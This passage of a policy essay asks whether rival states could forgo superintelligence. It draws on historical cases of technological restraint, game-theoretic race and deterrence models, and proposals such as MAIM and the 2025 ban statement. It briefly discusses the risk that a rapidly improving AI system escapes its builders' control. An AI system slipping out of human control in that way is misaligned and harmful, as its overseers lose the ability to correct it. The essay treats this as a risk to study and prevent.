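Grace then listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of concern for safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers in recombinant DNA, who combined genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and later prohibited certain experiments. Even a very valuable technology can develop slowly when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939. Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people commonly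 think.

### The AI Impacts case studies

Grace's list mixes delays with refusals and mostly omits how much anyone gave up. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is more systematic. It covers cases where someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it might lose money doesn't count. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a promising one and work through a standard set of questions, including how much value people gave up and why.

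AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the three case studies Jeffrey Heninger has completed, on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering here means releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research on it. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from not running them at $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives.

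AI Impacts found that social norms restrained people most when backed by enforceable regulation. If Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator, it would probably have paid fines and lost its standing in medicine. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something good.

A few scientists can strongly influence a young field. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. So a norm that depends on a few prestigious people may hold back a whole field and still collapse quickly.

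AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt these cases is that it's unclear who would have received the money. Faster vaccines would have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but perhaps not much more to Pfizer than slower ones. If so, Pfizer had only a modest incentive to speed up. Three cases are also too few to show how often restraint succeeds, so it helps to look at others that are more relevant to superintelligence.

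### Cloning people and editing their genes

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, so cloning a person is probably feasible, but nobody has produced a verified case. Grace thinks cloning and genetic modification would make countries more competitive, and points out that countries have avoided them without explicitly coordinating. The United Nations did adopt a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it isn't binding.

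The coordination against human cloning is impressive, but the temptation was weak. Cloning fits Barnett and colleagues' rule for two reasons. Its benefits would come slowly, as they point out, and infertile couples have other treatments.

The restraint on heritable genome editing has already failed once. A person's descendants can inherit edits made to that person's genes as an embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had already been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places, to try to make them resistant to HIV. China imprisoned him for three years.

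Governments and scientists reaffirmed the norm after the breach. *Artificial Intelligence for CRISPR Guide RNA Design* (2025) cites a survey published in 2020, which found that about 70 of 96 countries had banned or suspended human germline editing. It also reports that in 2021 a World Health Organization panel recommended continuing the moratorium until scientists had met strict conditions for safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed.

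Companies are now working towards the technical conditions. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a gathering of about 100 people in Berkeley, some of whom wanted to engineer smarter and stronger children as well as prevent disease. In 2025, reporters identified three start-ups interested in editing embryos for pregnancies. One of these, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which says it focuses solely on research into severe inherited disease. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin's scientists test gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Making a baby from an edited embryo remains illegal in the United States.

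All of this research can be done without breaching the moratorium. But a moratorium that lasts only until a technique is safe gives people a reason to make it safe, and each success weakens the case for keeping the moratorium. Supporters of a conditional ban may want this. Anyone who hopes to block the genetic route to superintelligence permanently would need to justify the ban on grounds other than safety.

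### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it, and then built up a huge secret weapons programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed only in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western intelligence services.

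Writers who favour restraint tend to count biological weapons as a case where it worked. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, lists advanced bioweapons among the technologies that humanity has chosen either not to develop or to stop advancing. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) dates the restraint from about the 1940s, but the United States ran an offensive programme until 1969 and the Soviet Union ran one for about two decades longer.

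The convention's achievements are harder to measure. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that people delayed or abandoned, the law scholar Matthijs Maas claims only that states slowed various programmes or limited their effectiveness. Most states today probably have no biological weapons programme, but they may not have given up much. Germs are slow and hard to aim, and they can infect the army that releases them. A state with nuclear weapons also has a more dependable way to deter an attack. But the Soviet Union developed biological weapons despite having thousands of nuclear ones, so having a substitute doesn't ensure that a government will hold back.

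### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are Barnett and colleagues' best example of a technology too useful to give up. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, offering to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority. The Americans would have kept their bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected these terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who treat those years as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The review also reports the lesson another group drew for AI, which is that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

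Restraint has been more successful since then. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today nine do. According to Verfassungsblog, states undertook or considered between about 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If that count includes all nine nuclear states, 22 to 29 of the programmes (71–76%) have left no arsenal. Some of these were never more than proposals, but South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden gave up a serious programme although it belonged to no military alliance.

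States have also declined to build particular kinds of weapons. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton version, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Both kinds of weapons were easier to give up because states with ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city.

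Whether all this counts as success depends on the aim. Efforts to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to every state that could build them have largely succeeded for over fifty years, but an effort to keep anyone from having them would have failed in 1945.

### Civil nuclear power

Nuclear power is unusual because we can estimate fairly well what people gave up. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes how differently countries have treated it. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and came to generate 70% of its electricity from it. Italy voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed its four plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum, soon after the Fukushima accident. Germany decided to close its plants because of that accident, although the Japanese government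 has confirmed only one death from the radiation. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of Germany's plants cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and caused 1,100 additional early deaths a year from air pollution.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes when a plant was half-built, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Apart from two units in Georgia, no reactor begun after 1978 had been completed by 2023. AI Impacts estimates the loss by assuming that, under better rules, nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal and would replace coal for 20% of American supply. That is 800 million of 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so the saving would be $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per million megawatt-hours and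 nuclear power about 0.03, so the switch would also prevent roughly 20,000 early deaths a year.

These are large losses, but $16 billion is only about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, and replacing natural gas would have saved almost no money. Few people noticed the losses because they still had electricity. As Barnett and colleagues would expect, countries that gave up nuclear power still got nearly everything it could have given them.

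But part of the cost resulted from the restraint itself. Engineers normally learn to build something more cheaply as they build more of it, with the cost falling by a constant fraction each time total output doubles. If that fraction is 20%, for example, the cost after five doublings is 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the original, but an industry that stops after two doublings is stuck at 64%. Opponents who stop a technology early can thus keep it expensive, and people may later conclude that it was never worth having. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, uses this history to dispute Bostrom's early claim that bans will probably fail against any feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen argues that public opposition can greatly reduce a technology's commercial potential.

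Demand can also revive a technology that people had set aside. By 2025, technology companies looking for electricity to run AI were leading a new wave of interest in nuclear power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States have discussed limits on them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Keaten (2021) reported in *Nations renew talks on 'killer robots' as deal hopes narrow* that hopes of a deal were already narrowing at the treaty's review conference in December 2021.

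The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Campaigners wanted it to grant a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. After a week of talks, delegates agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, and the accord need not be binding. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate.

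Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in some conflicts, though not yet widely. Such weapons can give an army an immediate advantage. For example, a drone that chooses its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban, since software may be the only difference between a drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire and one that doesn't. Under the consensus rule, the states with the most to lose from a ban can veto it.

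### Testing the rule

The table compares the six cases. Apart from the money lost by forgoing nuclear power, most of the entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Capable actors | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatments | Hard before birth | Many laboratories | About 30 years, no verified breach |
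| Heritable genome editing | Large for a few families, slow for states | Embryo screening, for most families | Hard before birth | Many laboratories | About a decade, one known breach |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful, especially for nuclear powers | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hard | Dozens of states | Since 1975 by treaty, with a vast Soviet breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large and quick | An ally's weapons, for some states | Fairly easy | Dozens of states | Over 50 years for most states, never for all |
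| Civil nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year per country | Coal, gas and renewables | Very easy | Dozens of states | Decades in some countries, never in others |
| Autonomous weapons | Large and quick | Remotely piloted weapons, in part | Very hard | Many states and firms | No general restraint yet |

Cloning, genome editing and nuclear power all fit Barnett and colleagues' rule, because their gains came slowly or people could get something similar another way. Autonomous weapons also fit, because their gains come quickly and the strongest military powers have refused to give them up.

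Decisions to forgo nuclear weapons are harder to explain by the availability of a substitute. Barnett and colleagues could answer that West Germany and Japan did have one, because the United States promised to defend them with its own bombs. That answer works much less well for Sweden, which had no such promise, and for South Africa, which gave up weapons it already had. Individual states can evidently forgo a quick and unique military advantage, but in none of the cases here did every state capable of gaining one give it up.

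Challenge trials and geoengineering also fit the rule poorly because both promised very large benefits fairly quickly. The benefits of challenge trials would have gone mainly to the public, which may explain why companies didn't fight for them. This explanation works less well for geoengineering, because a country that received only 1% of the estimated benefit would gain $10–100 billion a year, at least as much as the whole programme would cost. Still, AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering yet, because the costs of warming are not yet very high. If those costs rise steeply and every government still holds back, geoengineering will become the best counterexample to Barnett and colleagues.

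For now, their rule describes reasonably well what makes restraint easy, especially if we add that restraint is easier when the benefits would go to somebody other than the builder. It is much weaker as a law about what is possible, because there are few cases in which a technology offered states a quick and overwhelming advantage, and most of those involve weapons.

### How superintelligence compares

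Superintelligence shares some features with technologies that people have restrained. Its developers need costly hardware, much as a nuclear programme needs reactors and enrichment plants, and AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if it continues to need such facilities. Superintelligence might also harm whoever released it, as a biological weapon might. For this reason, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' page *Can a technology really be stopped?* rejects the argument that the benefits of superintelligence make it irresistible, as Grace and Borretti do. It concedes that people associate nuclear power with ruined cities and AI with harmless chatbots, but treats this as a failure to understand the threat, which could change.

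In most other respects, superintelligence resembles the cases where people failed to give up a technology. If it could be controlled, its owner would benefit quickly and keep much of the benefit. According to Verfassungsblog, two things helped states and companies give up technologies in the past: a long and uncertain path of development with no profitable uses along the way, and public aversion. Both are weaker or missing for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also notes that the usual historical analogies involve modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful before developers would have to stop.

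Data centres are easy to find, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. A nuclear power plant under construction soon becomes obvious, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Many people have also built careers in AI, and a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering research would have been easier to establish before they did.

Superintelligence may differ most from these technologies in how much failure the world can tolerate. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that stops half of them removes about half the danger. The general restraint on genome editing survived He Jiankui's breach. But a single superintelligence might endanger everyone. Suppose four developers could build one, and each independently refrained with a probability of 75%, close to the share of nuclear programmes that left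 no arsenal. The chance that all four refrained would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Developers don't decide independently, and a rule that bound them all could do much better. Still, if one superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, a success rate that counts as good for nuclear weapons would be poor for superintelligence.

### The cases nobody sees

All these comparisons depend on which cases historians know about. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper analysis, and he thinks the true number may be higher. People remember weapons that armies used more readily than proposals that committees quietly rejected, which end up in footnotes or leave no record. Even when a record survives, later readers may assume that the technology would never have worked and that nobody gave anything up. If Maas is right, people who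 think restraint is hopeless have been looking at an unrepresentative sample.

It is just as easy to overestimate how often people have shown restraint. AI Impacts looks for cases in which people resisted the temptation to build a technology, so its collection can't show how often they gave in. Some abandoned technologies were also just bad ideas. The nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, was expensive as well as dangerous, so cancelling it may have taken little restraint. Secret programmes also make restraint look more successful than it is. In 1985, a historian might have counted Soviet biological weapons as a success for arms control because the programme was still secret.

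Restraint that has lasted so far may not last much longer. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the thirty years since Dolly's birth. If the chance of someone cloning a person were 1% a year, the probability of thirty years without a case would be 74%. At 5% a year it would still be 21%, so the record can't rule out that rate, and at that rate someone would more likely than not clone a person within the next fourteen years. Even thirty years may overstate the evidence, because cloning a person may have been too difficult for much of that time. Nobody had cloned a monkey from an ordinary body cell until shortly before 2018.

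## Can rivals who both want superintelligence agree not to build it?

Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme without needing the Soviet Union to give up anything in return. The United States and China would find it much harder to forgo superintelligence independently, because each might fear that the other would build one and use it to dominate the world. People often argue that this competition makes refusal impossible because it is a prisoner's dilemma. If China builds a superintelligence, the United States is better off building one too. If China holds back, the United States can gain the advantage by building one. China can reason in the same way, so both build, even if both would have preferred that neither did.

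In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, then warned that a moratorium by America alone would give China an enormous advantage. The think tank pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a route to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The warning may be right, but it doesn't rule out both countries stopping. Whether they could depends on how much they value each outcome, and especially on how likely a superintelligence is to destroy its builder along with everyone else.

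### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a superintelligence, with payoffs chosen only for illustration. A state that builds one and keeps control of it gets 10. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each state, living under a rival's success is worth 2, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to each. If the risk of catastrophe is p, a state that builds alone expects 10(1 − p) − 100p. This is more than the 6 from mutual restraint only if p is below (10 − 6)/(10 + 100), or about 3.6%.

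If the risk is 2%, the pessimists about cooperation are right. Building alone is worth 7.8 to a state, compared with 6 if neither builds, so each would break an agreement if it could. If both build and are equally likely to win, each expects 3.88, which is worse than if neither had built.

At a risk of 10%, the payoffs to a state are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
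| State holds back | 6 | −8.2 |
| State builds | −1 | −4.6 |

Each state now does better by holding back if its rival does too (6 against −1). If its rival builds, it still does better by building (−4.6 against −8.2), because it would rather have a chance of winning if somebody is going to take the risk anyway. The states are therefore in an assurance game, where restraint by both and racing by both are each stable, and neither state wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping.

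The values in the table determine how much trust they need. If the rival will hold back with probability r, holding back is worth 6r − 8.2(1 − r) and building is worth −r − 4.6(1 − r). Holding back is better if r is above about 34%.

So far the risk has been assumed to be the same however many states are building. But two states racing each other may take fewer precautions than one state building alone. If a race raises the risk above about 13%, while a lone builder's risk stays at 10%, each state does better by not building, whatever its rival does.

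Fear of the rival makes agreement harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that officials may adopt the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Suppose that living under a rival's superintelligence is as bad as a catastrophe, at −100 instead of 2. At a 10% risk, a state still does better to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will, but it must now be about 88% confident, up from 34%. Agreement is still possible in this example, but a small suspicion is enough to prevent it.

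The states may also disagree about the risk. If one thinks it is 2% and the other thinks it is 10%, the first will build superintelligence whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will build it too. Persuading only one government that superintelligence is dangerous is therefore not enough to stop either from building it.

### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition makes developers careless. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between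 teams. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who finishes first more than differences in safety do.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, where e is the enmity between teams. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is at least 1, every team takes full precautions. With μ and e both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

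Knowing more about capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows either capability. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. Once capabilities are public, a leader with an advantage of Δ over the runner-up chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. If the leader were more cautious, the runner-up would be tempted to take even greater risks to overtake it. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

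The value of a lead gives some support to the 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that America could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead that way. Racing also might not produce a lead, because the other side could speed up in response.

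Arms control inspections could reveal information that makes a later race more dangerous. Inspectors who check that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn how close it is to superintelligence. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides might start racing, knowing that they were about equally close.

Armstrong and colleagues don't let any team decline to build, however, so we can't use their model to judge whether rivals could agree to stop. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success just as bad as a disaster, so it is more reckless than a state that considers extinction far worse than defeat.

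### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues model a race in which states can pause and a catastrophe can do more harm than winning safely does good. Each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which removes that risk but slows it down. C is the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and they are fairly sure what superintelligence would require. Under the model's formulas, both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other's choice, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If they are twice as uncertain, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing while the other pauses is then less likely to decide who wins. The thresholds also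 fall if the winner's advantage is smaller.

Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway, but the laggard always races because a gamble is its only real chance. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Pausing to set an example would achieve little for the leader, and diplomats would do better to focus on the laggard.

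These thresholds are tentative. The 15% is a loose estimate from expert surveys, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. The model also treats the decision as a single choice by a single ruler, whereas an American president has to think about the next election. When both states pause in the model, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, so the results apply to a conditional ban. A permanent ban would probably be harder to agree on, because neither state could ever benefit from having a superintelligence.

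In practice, governments act on their own estimates of C. Roussel and colleagues think these estimates are rising. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. But a government can set up an institute with very little harm to its own AI industry. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration, which aims for "global AI dominance", has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

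### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that the race would be disastrous even for the side that was winning.

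A decisive advantage would have to include the power to stop a nuclear state from retaliating. China and Russia would therefore regard an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres before it was finished. America could avoid that risk only if its rivals didn't know about the project, didn't understand it, or thought they could win themselves. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. Rivals who didn't understand what superintelligence meant wouldn't be racing, so America would have no reason to race against them. And if they expected to win, the race would be close, and America would have no time to spare for safety. Rivals could also keep up with little effort if their spies stole the work, and would have more reason to attack if their spies couldn't get it.

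Even if no war broke out, the winner might lose control of its system. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm every other army and AI, because slower progress would give rivals time to copy it or intervene. But fast progress would also leave little time to develop ways to control it. And if the winner did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. They could use it to end democracy in the United States, even if the country had entered the race to protect democracy.

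Katzke and Futerman therefore think states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Verification needn't be perfect, because a state only has to think its rival is likely enough to be complying. In their illustration, the payoffs seem meant to be 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together, and 0 for holding back alone. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will.

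The weakest part of their argument is the dilemma about what rivals understand. A government could take superintelligence seriously enough to spend billions on it but not seriously enough to risk a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other to stop what would look like harmless activity, although they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. They also worry that a race would make war a more likely outcome of a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

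The argument also has little force against people who race for other reasons. A company, for example, may just want the profits from each more capable model. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make a treaty easier to check. Such a clear distinction seems doubtful while companies sell the same models they hope will lead to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman admit that the distinction would become harder to draw if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

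### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals can't trust one another to hold back, they might still threaten one another into it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start covertly, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

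Hendrycks and colleagues claim that something like this is already the default, since large training runs need conspicuous buildings and any one rival might be able to stop them. They also want governments to make the arrangement safer. According to Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, their suggestions include building data centres far from cities, distinguishing clearly between acceptable and threatening projects, and using AI to help with inspections. They hope to delay superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

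Unlike an agreement in an assurance game, deterrence could work between states that both think the risk of catastrophe is small, as long as each fears the other's superintelligence. In the earlier example, at a 2% risk, building alone is worth 7.8 and mutual restraint only 6. Suppose that sabotage would return both states to mutual restraint but reduce the builder's payoff by a further 3. The builder then gets 7.8 if the sabotage fails and 3 if it succeeds, so it does better to hold back if it thinks the sabotage has more than about a 38% chance of succeeding.

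Mowshowitz points out, however, that each side must believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously and would really attack, and that the attack would either work or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognise than the last step before superintelligence. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, so everyone knows when to retaliate, whereas AI research has no such moment. A state could keep moving forward in steps that each seemed too small to justify a war.

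Sabotage might also achieve too little. Mowshowitz doubts that it would reliably delay a well-funded project even by months, and expects sabotage to get harder as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better defences could be dangerous, because if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes. Protecting laboratories against theft, though otherwise sensible, would then leave rivals to choose between bombing the laboratories and doing nothing.

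In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They conclude that threats of sabotage are likely anyway, so states should act to make them less dangerous. This is a good reason to prepare, even for someone who expects deterrence to fail. The case for relying on deterrence is weaker because, as Mowshowitz notes, states have seldom launched preventive strikes, even when strikes would have made strategic sense.

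Deterrence also runs into the practical problems of a treaty. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, compares the proposal with his earlier call for a moratorium that its members would enforce, if necessary, by bombing a rogue data centre. Under either plan, somebody must recognise a dangerous level of progress in time to stop it. A treaty at least lets the parties agree in advance on what level is dangerous. Without one, each side has to guess what level the other will tolerate, and a wrong guess could start a war.

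### Two countries and a few companies

Borretti thinks the prisoner's dilemma is a bad argument that superintelligence is inevitable, because China can understand the danger as well as anyone in the West and doesn't want to be destroyed either. He adds that only the United States and China are in the race. In the early nuclear age, Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb, and even a country as poor as North Korea eventually built one, whereas in AI, he says, "Even all of Europe is not relevant". He concludes that the case for calling nuclear proliferation inevitable was once much stronger than the case for calling superintelligence inevitable is now.

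Restraint is easier to sustain with fewer rivals. In the worked example, a state at a 10% risk needed to believe its one rival was at least 34% likely to hold back. If it had four rivals, any one of whom could spoil the agreement, and the payoffs stayed the same, it would need at least a 34% chance that all four held back. If the rivals decided independently, it would have to be about 76% confident in each of the four, or about 89% confident in each if there were nine. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect restraint to become harder to sustain as more states join.

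Companies matter less here than countries, provided that governments are willing to act. Two American firms may be unable to trust each other, but Congress could bind both with one law, whereas nobody can pass a law that binds both the United States and China. But a government that relies on its companies for advice may be slow to pass such a law, and the firms' owners have far more to gain from winning than the average citizen does.

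Rendall and colleagues mention a survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence in 2020, some of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Nearly all of these projects lack the money to reach the frontier today, so they don't refute Borretti, but they show that the field is small because of cost rather than lack of interest. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement between two countries would then have to include dozens, and extending an existing agreement would be much easier than starting negotiations then.

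### Does expecting a race bring one about?

In an assurance game, the outcome can depend on what each state expects its rival to do. With the payoffs in the table, a state will hold back if it thinks its rival is 50% likely to do the same, but will build if it thinks the chance is only 20%. If both are told that the race is inevitable and believe it, they will both race, and each will see the other's behaviour as proof that the prediction was right. The prediction doesn't change the outcome at a 2% risk, because both would have raced anyway, or when both states racing is so much more dangerous than one building alone that each does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

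Borretti describes how people act when they are certain that superintelligence will come soon. An executive thinks that his own company should build it first, and an official thinks about beating China. Safety researchers look for ways to make superintelligence go well and may never ask whether they should try to stop it. Each response is reasonable if superintelligence is coming soon, and together they help to bring it about.

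Some evidence suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. Rendall and colleagues argue that China isn't obviously acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI and global risk, who concluded that people associated with the United States had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they have a commercial interest in it. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China. But if Americans keep announcing a race, China may feel compelled to join it.

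Alibaba's plans show that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence, though a company's ambitions are weak evidence of its government's. China could also be racing in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. So it would be rash for the United States to assume either that China is holding back or that it is racing. Wrongly assuming that China is racing would be the harder mistake to discover, because a Chinese race that began in response to an American one would look much the same as one China had always planned.

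The United States has made a mistake of this kind before. It started the Manhattan Project largely because physicists feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else carried on. Within five years, the Soviet Union had become the nuclear rival that the United States had feared Germany would be.

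## What would a ban on superintelligence have to do?

Rivals giving up superintelligence together would have to agree on what the ban covers, how to check on one another, and when the ban could end. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is specific only about the last of these. The one-sentence statement, given in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would keep a ban in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's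 chief strategist, as signatories. A signatory writing in Asia Times contrasted the statement with a 2023 open letter that asked only for a temporary pause.

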